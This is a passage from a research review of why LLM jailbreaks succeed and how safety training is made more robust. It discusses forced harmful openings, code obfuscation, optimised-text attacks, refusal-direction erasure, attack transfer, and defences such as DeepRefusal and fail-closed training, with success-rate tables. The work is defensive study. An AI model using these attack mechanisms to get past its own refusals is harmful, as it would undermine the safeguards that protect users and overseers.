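Code obfuscation behaves much like the common cause in the toy model. Chua and colleagues explain that their training can only amplify a harm signal that is already present, and code-obfuscated prompts produce almost none. Ordinary refusal training on the same data had the same problem. It cut the success rates of the other three attacks to 9% or less, but code obfuscation's success rate rose to 45.5%.

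This limit isn't fixed, though. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, the coupling method reduced the success rate of code obfuscation attacks from 69% to 24%. But Chua and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. Coupling makes the two signals less independent, so an attacker who knew about it might try to suppress both by targeting the weaker one.

### Whether the surviving mechanisms are enough

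The toy model assumes that one surviving check always produces a refusal. But components in a transformer add their outputs to a shared total, so a surviving check can lose to components that push towards answering. Suppose again that there are five independent checks and a jailbreak gets past each half the time. Its chance of success depends heavily on how many survivors a refusal requires:

| Surviving checks needed for a refusal | Chance that the jailbreak succeeds |
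|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 81.3% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

Five checks are no better than one if refusal requires a majority of them, and much worse if it requires all five. All five could be required if the components form a chain, in which one detects harm, another passes the signal on and a third turns it into a refusal. The effective number of components could be five in every row of the table, so a measure of spread doesn't distinguish backups from links in a chain.

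Spreading safety across more components gives an attacker more ways to break it if every component is needed, but not if the components can substitute for one another. Real models may contain both arrangements, but at least one experiment suggests the first. Zhou and colleagues made Llama-2 unsafe by disabling just one attention head per prompt, which would be surprising if other heads could fully take over. However, they disabled the heads directly, and a prompt may not be able to disable a single head as precisely.

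He and colleagues provide some evidence that a safety mechanism can stay active during a jailbreak and still fail to produce a refusal. In Llama-2-7b, they identified the attention head that contributes most to refusal words and the one that contributes most to words of agreement. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 was the refusal head's usual level on harmful requests and the agreement head's usual level on harmless ones.

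Nested fiction reduced the refusal head's activity to 0.10. An optimised-text attack and the attacker-model rewriting both left it at 0.9997, almost its full level. These two attacks instead raised the agreement head's activity to 0.98, from −0.02 on plain harmful requests. The refusal head was still active under both attacks, but something else outweighed it.

These two attacks succeeded on only 24% and 30% of requests. If the averages include failed attempts, they may overstate how active the refusal head was when the attacks worked. But Chua and colleagues looked only at successful jailbreaks and also found the refusal signal active under the rewriting attack. Similarly, Hu and colleagues report that under attacks using optimised text, an earlier pattern of activity linked to refusal often persists after the attack has suppressed the signal at the end of the prompt. There is therefore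 reasonable support for the premise that some mechanisms keep working, but much less for the premise that they are enough to produce a refusal.

The strength of the mechanisms may matter as much as their number. He et al. found the main refusal and agreement heads in the same places in Llama-2-7b and Vicuna-7b, yet the seven attacks succeeded 23% to 41% of the time on Llama and 44% to 68% on Vicuna. Llama-2's default system prompt may again explain some of that gap.

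### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

If most jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, adding checks that share it will do little to stop them, but fixing the weakness could stop many attacks. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have asked different questions.

In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on four models' activations for harmless prompts, plain harmful prompts and one type of jailbreak, made with optimised text. When they added two other types of jailbreak to the test set, accuracy stayed above 90% in most layers of three of the four models. This suggests that different types of jailbreak produce similar activations.

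But these classifiers only had to recognise jailbreaks, not predict whether they would work. Jailbreak prompts are often long and odd, which may be enough to identify them. The jailbreaks and the plain harmful prompts also came from different collections of requests, which could have made them easier to tell apart.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) attempted the harder task of predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed, using 10,800 attempts and 35 attack methods. Its probes predicted success well for the kinds of attack they were trained on, but they transferred only to attacks in the same family. The paper concludes that different jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms.

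An experiment by Ball and colleagues is the best evidence that different jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated the average change it made to Vicuna's activations. These vectors were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. They then took 20 successful jailbreaks of each of 12 types and subtracted one type's vector from the activations as the model ran. The vector from an attack that discourages refusal phrases stopped 239 of the 240 jailbreaks. The model still answered harmless questions, so it was not simply refusing everything.

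But part of the effect wasn't specific to jailbreaking. A random vector of the same size left 79% of the jailbreaks working on average, while a vector made from Italian translations left only 38%. Translation into Italian almost never jailbreaks Vicuna, so that vector shouldn't contain much of a jailbreak mechanism.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports that subtracting a jailbreak vector from successful prompts restored nearly all the refusals, while adding it to refused prompts made only 20% to 70% of them succeed. This asymmetry may help to reconcile the earlier findings. Removing a component that jailbreaks share can be enough to reverse an attack, even if adding it is not enough to make one work. Different jailbreaks may produce the same effect late in the process by different means. If so, the late stage would be a good place for a defender to intervene,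 though it would be unwise to put all the checks there.

### Attackers who don't need to know where safety is

An attacker can search for prompts that produce harmful answers without knowing anything about the model's internals. The attacker can use the same search whichever layers the safeguards are in.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide related evidence in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models and measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text, by checking whether both models place the same harmless prompts close together. When two models were very similar in this sense, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Some less similar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity isn't the only factor.

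Angell and colleagues then trained models to imitate another model, using only its answers to harmless requests. This made the imitator's representations more similar to the original's, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better on the original. Since the imitator never saw how the original refuses, the weakness seems to lie partly in how models represent text in general. Adding more safety checks that depend on those representations would therefore leave the weakness in place. But none of the 20 models was trained to spread safety, so this doesn't show that such training would fail.

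The best reply is that redundancy lengthens the attacker's search. In the earlier example of independent checks that a prompt gets past half the time, an attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 32 tries on average to beat five checks, and 1,024 to beat ten. If the attacker can tell when a prompt has got past one more check, and can keep that progress, each check takes two tries on average, so five checks take 10 tries and ten take 20. The number of tries then grows in proportion to the number of checks instead of exponentially.

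A plain refusal gives an attacker little feedback of this kind. The model's next-token probabilities give more, and an attacker with the weights can calculate them for any prompt. An open model that resembles the target might provide some of the same information. The low estimate also assumes that progress against one check doesn't undo progress against another. Redundancy would be much more useful if wording that got past one check tended to trigger another.

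Adding checks also increases over-refusal. If each of five independent checks wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and any one of them can trigger a refusal, the model refuses 9.6% of harmless requests. Requiring at least two checks to flag a request reduces that to 0.4%, but it raises the jailbreak's chance of success from 3.1% to 18.8%.

Separate accuracy figures don't show whether two checks fail independently. A detector that Zhao and colleagues built from Qwen2's own harm signal caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. Together they would miss about 21% if their errors were independent, 25% if Llama Guard caught nothing new, and 7% if they never caught the same prompt. A researcher would have to compare their errors prompt by prompt to find out how much they overlap.

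Checks are more likely to be independent if they look at different things. One could look at the model's own answer, since harm disguised in the request may still be detectable there. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. Under the persona and rewriting attacks, the harm and refusal signals were again about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. Under code obfuscation they were weaker, but still distinguishable from those in harmless answers. The model kept answering even when the signals were strong. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the refusal signal arriving too late to change the course of the answer.

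## How far into the answer safety training reaches

A model that has begun to comply with a harmful request tends to continue, even when harm is still detectable in its activations. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that this happens because safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. They called this shallow safety alignment, and much of the later work on "deep" safety builds on their paper.

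Chat models tend to begin refusals with the same few phrases. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues forced base models, which had no safety training, to open their answers with phrases like these. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests without a forced opening, but to only 2.1% to 16.4% with one, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models learn in pretraining that text which starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

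Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by making refusal openings likely and leaving everything after them alone. To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position of a harmful answer. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at position $t$ is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

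where $v$ runs over every possible next token and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. If there were only two possible tokens, and the aligned model gave the refusing one a probability of 99% while the base model gave it 10%, the divergence would be about 2.2. In both the Llama and Gemma models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

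This measure also picks up differences unrelated to safety. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the tokens that a Llama base model still favoured more than the chat model did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens, and some of the remaining divergence may have been due to style.

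Shallow alignment would explain why forcing the opening of an answer works so well as a jailbreak. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. Shallow alignment would also explain why harmful fine-tuning undoes safety so quickly. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. A modified training objective that mainly limited changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens kept the rate at 4.6% after a full run of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 88.9% without the modified objective.

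"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tries to extend safety training further into the answer by using examples that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 256 harmful requests, with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer placed before the refusal half the time. The model then diverged more from the base model at later token positions, and attacks that forced the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer succeeded only 4.5% of the time. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

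### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues suggested that ordinary training never shows the model what to do after a harmful opening. People don't naturally write examples in which an answer begins with bomb-making instructions and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what would follow one.

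Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turned the point about reinforcement learning into a theorem. Give every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected score once the model has written $t$ tokens. The contribution of position $t$ to the training gradient is

$$\mathbf{g}_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

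where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_\theta$ for its predictions. A position contributes only if the choice of token there affects how harmful the answer is likely to be. If the first five tokens settle the matter, $h_t$ stops changing after the fifth, and every later position contributes exactly zero. Young calls that cut-off the harm horizon and concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment, however well developers carry it out.

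That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a weight update from the opening of an answer can still change what the model predicts later. Also, the opening of a real answer rarely determines completely whether the answer is harmful. Young does cover cases where the opening only partly determines harm, in which the gradient from a position shrinks along with that position's influence on harm.

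Young's proposed fix penalises the model at every position after a harmful start where it fails to begin a recovery. In the idealised solution, this adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of a recovery token at position $t$, where $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it fades along the answer. If the base model would start to recover 1% of the time, then with $\mu = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the probability of recovery is 49% at token 10 but only 6% at token 100. With no fading, it would be 60% at every position, but the model would also move further from its base model, which may reduce its abilities.

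*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason, which applies to training on example answers or on preferences between answers. Autoregressive consistency is the paper's name for a model's tendency to continue text the way it began. After "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so training on those later tokens changes it little. Formally, if the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights is below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant.

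When the assumption was checked on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the square root equals 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction. The theorem explains the tendency better than it explains its size.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) stopped the early part of a model's answer from attending to a forced opening. In a base model with no safety training, this cut harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention elsewhere left them at 64%. Forced openings therefore seem to work mainly because language models continue what they have started, and only in small part because the openings disable something specific to safety.

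### Recovering later in the answer

Recovery training protects best against the cases it covers. Lyu and colleagues repeated it on Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful openings of 50 tokens. Attacks that forced the model to begin with a harmful opening then succeeded 3.8% of the time when the opening was 25 tokens long, 9.0% at 50 tokens and 20.9% at 100. When a 50-token harmful passage came partway through a refusal instead of at the start, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time.

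They then trained the model on harmful passages at many positions, choosing for each example the position the current model handled worst. This cut the success rate of 50-token passages inside a refusal to 3.4%, while the rate for forced openings of the same length was 11.0%. A model can recover well from a harmful opening and less well from a harmful passage later in the answer, and a single figure for token depth would not show this difference.

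*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures depth by how much alignment lowers the probability of each token in an unsafe answer, a more direct measure than KL divergence. Its staged training raised this suppression, averaged over tokens 20 to 100, from 3.3 to 9.0 on a logarithmic scale. It also made models more robust to forced openings.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, with much longer harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens. After 500 tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, so its protection had weakened considerably but was far from gone. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens. Recovery training was also fragile, since 50 steps of harmless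 fine-tuning cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusals after 100-token openings from 90% to 10%.

Any-Depth Alignment does not change the model's weights. Chat models use special tokens to mark where the assistant's turn begins, and in training, refusals come straight after these tokens. The method inserts the tokens again at intervals while the model is writing. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system stops the answer if they contain a refusal. In the other, a probe reads the activations at the inserted tokens, and the system stops the answer if the probe detects harm.

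On Gemma-2-9B, after 500 harmful tokens, the first version produced refusals 79% to 94% of the time, and the probe caught at least 99.7% of cases. The probe's detection rate stayed close to 100% at up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested. Because the probe is a filter that reads activations, its accuracy is weak evidence of the model's own resistance. But the results show that information about harm remains available deep into an answer, even when the model doesn't act on it.

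### Deciding before answering

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short early stretch of text steers the rest, and try to place a better decision in it. Their model writes a line assessing the user's intent, then a line committing to comply or refuse, then its reply. They trained it with reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns. One version of the reward depends on whether the decision matches the known nature of the conversation, and another on a separate model's judgment of the reply.

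| Model | Safe answers, original | Safe answers, decision reward | Safe answers, judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |

These are averages over five sets of multi-turn attacks. The best of six other methods trained on the same data reached 86.3% on Llama and 85.7% on Qwen. The two Llama versions did worse on jailbreaks written by people, giving safe answers to 58.5% and 71.1% of them. On one standard test, over-refusal on Llama roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 20.4% and 21.6% for the two versions. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks.

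The written decision controls the reply. When Ma and colleagues overwrote it with a refusal, even the untrained models answered safely every time. Overwriting it with a decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe but affected the trained ones far less, so training had also changed what came after the decision.

How far that extra protection reached depended on the model. Ma and colleagues forced a decision to refuse and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. The trained Llama model lost its protection gradually as the supplied text grew longer, while the trained Qwen model was only slightly better protected than the untrained one.

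They also report that training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment stage, with the KL divergence peaking near the decision and then fading. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the divergence on answers written by the original model. Those answers contain no assessment or decision, so only the position numbers correspond to the assessment stage.

### Forced openings and other jailbreaks

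Most users of commercial systems can't force the opening of an answer, so the last column of this table matters more for them. Most of the figures are success rates before and after each kind of training. The forced-opening figures for Gemma are instead the share of answers without a refusal. The 80.4% in the last row comes from a comparison model that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on plain refusals.

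| Training, and who tested it | Model | Forced openings | Other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from harmful openings (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.0% → 4.5% | Optimised text: 65.6% → 19.0%; varied sampling settings: 54.9% → 11.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings (Bach and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.8% | Optimised text: 51.0% → 1.6% |
| Recovery from harmful openings (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B | About 99% → 39% to 53% | Automated paraphrasing: 92% → 94% |
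| Recovery at varied positions (Lyu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 80.4% → 11.0% | Optimised text: 34.5% → 2.5%; rewriting by an attacker model: 7.5% → 1.0% |

The gains against optimised text are large but not very surprising. Qi and colleagues point out that the automated search usually selects text that makes the model likely to begin its answer affirmatively, so it indirectly forces that opening. An attacker who knew about recovery training could aim the search at a longer stretch of the answer.

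Paraphrasing is a better test of whether token depth helps more generally, but it has produced little evidence. On Gemma, the result changed by only one prompt out of 50. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training made Llama-2 more robust to prompt attacks, though the model also refused more harmless requests. Lyu and colleagues' rewriting attacks seldom worked on Llama-2 to begin with.

Extra safety training of any kind might explain some of the gains. Lyu and colleagues ruled this out for forced openings by training a comparison model on plain refusals to the same requests. Forced openings still succeeded against it 75% to 84% of the time, so the gain came from the recovery examples. But for the other jailbreaks, Lyu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues compared their models only with the original chat model, with no additional training. Those comparisons can't separate the effect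 of token depth from the effect of more refusal training.

### Whether token depth means more layers

Token depth is separate from how widely safety is spread through the network, so these results aren't evidence that spreading it works. A transformer runs through all its layers again for every token it generates. One attention head in layer 12 could, in principle, detect harm at every position and trigger a refusal each time. That model would have great token depth even though its safety depended on a single head.

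Recovery training might still bring more components into use in practice, because detecting harm in a half-written answer may take different attention heads from detecting it in a request. But Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues measured their models' predictions and answers, not how much each layer or head contributed before and after training. In work on spread, Zong and colleagues located refusal in particular layers, and Huang and colleagues in particular heads, by counting refusals or harmful answers, but neither group examined how far into the answer the effect reached.

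Kwon's experiments come closest to measuring both how far refusal reaches into the answer and how widely it is spread across the network. On a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, Kwon forced an affirmative opening and then added the harm direction back to the activations at different points in a short answer. Adding it throughout restored refusals on 41% of requests, and adding it to the first half alone restored them on 42%. Adding it to the second half alone restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position restored 9%. Yet Kwon found no single component or direction that controlled the decision to refuse. Refusal in this model was apparently spread across many parts of the network, even though it depended on a short stretch of the answer.

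Evidence for the reverse case, token depth without spread, is less clear. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to steer away from harm throughout an answer, using an objective computed only from the last layer's activations. They report low success rates for six kinds of attack and one adaptive attack. But training on the last layer's output can change the weights of every earlier layer, so the result doesn't show which layers produce the new behaviour. The same caution applies to the probe in Any-Depth Alignment, since a signal readable at one layer may have taken many layers to compute.

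*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses "shallow" in a third sense, to describe refusals that draw on a small part of the model's moral knowledge. In four model architectures, the decision to refuse passed through only 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the special tokens that structure a chat. This result doesn't show how the model would behave 100 tokens later.

A single figure for how widely refusal is spread across a model's components is even harder to interpret in reasoning models, because the components that matter can change as the model writes. *First Token Matters* (2026) converted the activations at each layer directly into token predictions. At the first token of the reasoning, the last layers promoted words such as "Okay" over refusal words, whether or not the model went on to refuse. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examined a sudden drop in the refusal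 signal at the end of the reasoning and linked it to particular attention heads. A count of the components behind refusal could therefore differ between the start of the reasoning and the point just before the reply.

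## Models trained to spread refusal more widely

To test the hypothesis directly, researchers would train a model to spread refusal over more of the network and then try to jailbreak it. Three groups have come close by disabling attention heads or erasing refusal directions while training a model to refuse. Their models resisted most of the attacks the groups tried. A fourth study varied the opening words of refusals in the training data, which made refusal harder to erase from the activations, but it did not test jailbreak prompts.

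It is much less clear that the spreading caused the gains, because each kind of training also changed other things.

### Removing what refusal depends on

All three groups took away something the model normally needs in order to refuse, and trained it to refuse anyway.

Huang and colleagues took away attention heads. They collected each model's own answers to 256 harmful requests and to a set of harmless ones, then fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. On harmful requests they switched off each head at random with probability $\beta = 0.5$ and scaled up the others, so that a layer's attention output became

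$$\mathrm{Attn} = \sum_{h} \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,\mathbf{O}_h, \qquad m_h = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } \beta \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-\beta \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{O}_h$ is the output of head $h$. Dividing by $1-\beta$ keeps the average output the same. If a refusal needed one particular head, the model would fail on about half of its training passes. If any one of several heads were enough, they would rarely all be missing at once, so the training favours models with backups. On harmless requests Huang and colleagues left every head on.

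Huang and colleagues were motivated partly by the observation that jailbreak prompts lowered the combined refusal score of the eight most important heads in Llama-2. Different attacks affected different heads. One reduced the score of a head in layer 12 almost to zero while raising the score of another in layer 16. Huang and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit the concentration of safety in a few heads. But the score measures how much a head writes along the refusal direction, so any prompt that suppresses refusal would tend to lower it, whether or not refusal was concentrated in a few heads.

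Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, took away the refusal direction. Their method, DeepRefusal, uses a single direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ calculated from the original model. During fine-tuning, the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

$$\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)\prime} = \mathbf{h}_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_t^{(l)}$$

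where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches that each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Both must be on for the erasure to happen, so at the recommended setting of $p = 0.5$ it happens at a quarter of all layer and token positions. Later layers can write the direction back in, which should encourage more layers to produce it. Xie and colleagues also included recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, in which 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer come before the refusal.

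Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, went further and removed several directions at once. A fail-closed system, such as a lock that stays shut when the power fails, denies access when part of it breaks. They argue that current models do the opposite, because removing one direction is enough to stop them refusing.

Their training runs for ten rounds. Each round begins with a search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, using the optimiser that Wollschläger and colleagues developed. Coalson and Hong add this direction to those from earlier rounds and erase the whole set at every layer and token while training the model to refuse:

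$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - Q_k Q_k^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

Here the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. Training removes these directions on harmful requests, so the model has to learn a new way to refuse in each round. On harmless requests, training removes nothing and penalises any change from the original model's predictions.

These methods target different properties. Head dropout should spread refusal across more attention heads, and DeepRefusal at moderate settings should spread it across more layers. Fail-closed training is mainly meant to increase the refusal dimension.

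### Attack success before and after

Huang and colleagues report very large reductions in attack success on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Genetic search | Hierarchical genetic search | Optimised text | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
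| Qwen-2 | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

The training had small side effects. Across seven tests of general ability, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on science questions. Over-refusal also changed little, though some models already had high rates on the test, which was deliberately hard. Llama-2 went from refusing 79% of the harmless requests to 81%, and Qwen-2 went from 14.5% to 13.3%.

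DeepRefusal reduced the success rates of most attacks by similarly large amounts. On Mistral-7B, the success rate fell from 82.8% to 1.5% for jailbreaks written by people and from 82% to 8% for optimised text, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% for code obfuscation. The rate for code obfuscation fell much further on Llama-3-8B, from 87.1% to 0.2%, and on Gemma-7B, from 89.6% to zero.

Llama-3's general knowledge was almost unchanged, but its mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 72.4% and its conversation quality rating fell from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10. Most of this decline came from refusal training in general, since a version trained on the same data without erasure scored 72.1% in mathematics and 6.3 for conversation.

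Coalson and Hong tested five models with six kinds of attack: optimised text, genetic search, rewriting by an attacker model, human-written templates, persuasive rewriting, and a word-order attack that disguises the request. They also tested other defences, including DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's activations that make it answer harmfully, then trains the model to resist them. It does not try to create several refusal directions. The table gives average success rates over the six attacks.

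| Model | Original | Fail-closed | DeepRefusal | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |

Across all five models, fail-closed training had the lowest average, at 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training and 3.3% for DeepRefusal. Its lead was statistically significant over DeepRefusal but narrowly missed significance over latent adversarial training ($p = 0.051$). So latent adversarial training, which doesn't aim for redundancy, did about as well against jailbreaks.

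Fail-closed training had a clearer advantage in keeping the models useful. General ability scores hardly changed, and Llama-3 still complied with 92% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, down from 98%. Compliance fell further on Gemma-2-9B, from 100% to 76%, and on Llama-2, from 72% to 46%. DeepRefusal did worse on some models in this comparison, reducing Gemma-2-2B's compliance from 98% to 34%.

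The test had only 50 requests. Fail-closed training had used 200 others from the same benchmark, so over-refusal might be worse on less familiar requests. DeepRefusal's training data also included examples from this benchmark.

Coalson and Hong repeated the comparison on Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent model. DeepRefusal was slightly more robust than the fail-closed model, with an average attack success rate of 0.7% compared with 1.9%. But it complied with only 38% of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the fail-closed model complied with all of them.

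### Whether the extra step caused the gain

As with recovery training, extra refusal training alone might explain some of these gains. The right control is a second model trained on the same data and for the same amount of training, but with nothing removed.

Huang and colleagues have no such control, as they compare each model after head dropout only with the original model. They tried lower dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and report that these could lead to overfitting and noticeably worse general performance, but they don't give attack success rates for those versions.

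Xie and colleagues' controls suggest how much this omission could matter. On Llama-2, ordinary refusal training without a spreading step cut the success rate of code-obfuscation attacks from 49.0% to 0.4%, but raised that of optimised-text attacks from 34% to 42%. If the same holds for the smaller dataset that Huang and colleagues used, ordinary refusal training wouldn't explain why the success rate of a similar attack fell from 80% to zero in their tests. Dropout probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

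DeepRefusal has by far the best controls. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues tested refusal training with and without recovery examples, and with and without erasure of the refusal direction. Together these make a two-by-two experiment:

| Training on Llama-3-8B | Optimised text | Code obfuscation | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 24.0% | 87.1% | 86.8% |
| Plain refusals | 62.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% |
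| Plain refusals and recovery examples | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% |
| Plain refusals and erasure | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% |
| Recovery examples and erasure (DeepRefusal) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Erasure accounts for most of the improvement against code obfuscation, and recovery examples account for nearly all of the improvement against forced openings. One would expect this if token depth and spread within the network were separate properties. Against optimised text, neither method helped much alone, but together they reduced the attack success rate to 2%, plausibly because optimised text both suppresses the refusal signal and makes an affirmative opening more likely, so a model that resists only one of these effects still fails.

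The pattern varied by model. On Gemma-7B, recovery examples alone reduced the success rate of optimised text from 46% to 2%, leaving almost nothing for erasure to reduce. On Mistral-7B, the rate was still 40% with recovery examples alone, and adding erasure lowered it to 8%.

Even on Llama-3, the result depended on details that the argument for spreading refusal doesn't predict. When Xie and colleagues erased a separate direction at each layer instead of the same one throughout, attacks using optimised text succeeded 68% of the time, which is worse than with no erasure. When they recalculated the direction during training, that rate was 14%, but forced openings worked 76.2% of the time even with recovery examples. They report that recalculated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. The benefit therefore seems to require a good refusal direction, not just disruption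 across many layers.

The closest control for fail-closed training erases only the latest direction in each round, so the model can keep using the earlier ones. On Gemma-2-2B, four attacks succeeded about one-fifth as often against the model trained with the full method as against the control. The two models' scores for general ability and compliance were within about three percentage points of each other.

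That is good evidence that erasing several directions works better than erasing one. But the full method's rate was between 1% and 2%, which implies that the single-direction version had already reduced it from 54.8% to between 6% and 9%. Most of the reduction came without the step that is supposed to make the directions redundant. Coalson and Hong didn't train a model for ten rounds on the same refusals with nothing erased, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction required any erasure.

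### Whether robustness rose with spread

If spreading refusal explains the gains, models that spread it more widely should be more robust. DeepRefusal provides a partial test because Xie and colleagues varied the erasure probability $p$ on Llama-3-8B. They also attacked the trained models by erasing a refusal direction, calculated from either the original model or the trained one.

| $p$ | Positions erased in training | Optimised text | Code obfuscation | Original direction erased | Model's own direction erased | Over-refusal |
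|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22.0% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Models trained with more erasure were more robust, but the result for $p = 0.3$ fits the theory poorly. That model was almost immune to code obfuscation, yet erasing one direction still broke it 73.5% of the time. It no longer depended much on the original direction. The simplest interpretation is that refusal had moved to a new direction without becoming redundant, and that this was enough to stop one kind of jailbreak.

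The results for attacks with optimised text fit the theory better. Their success rate fell from 22% to 2% as $p$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5, over the same range in which the model stopped depending on a single direction. These results come from one base model, and $p$ measures how much Xie and colleagues disrupted training, not how widely refusal spread. They didn't measure how much each layer or head contributed to refusal.

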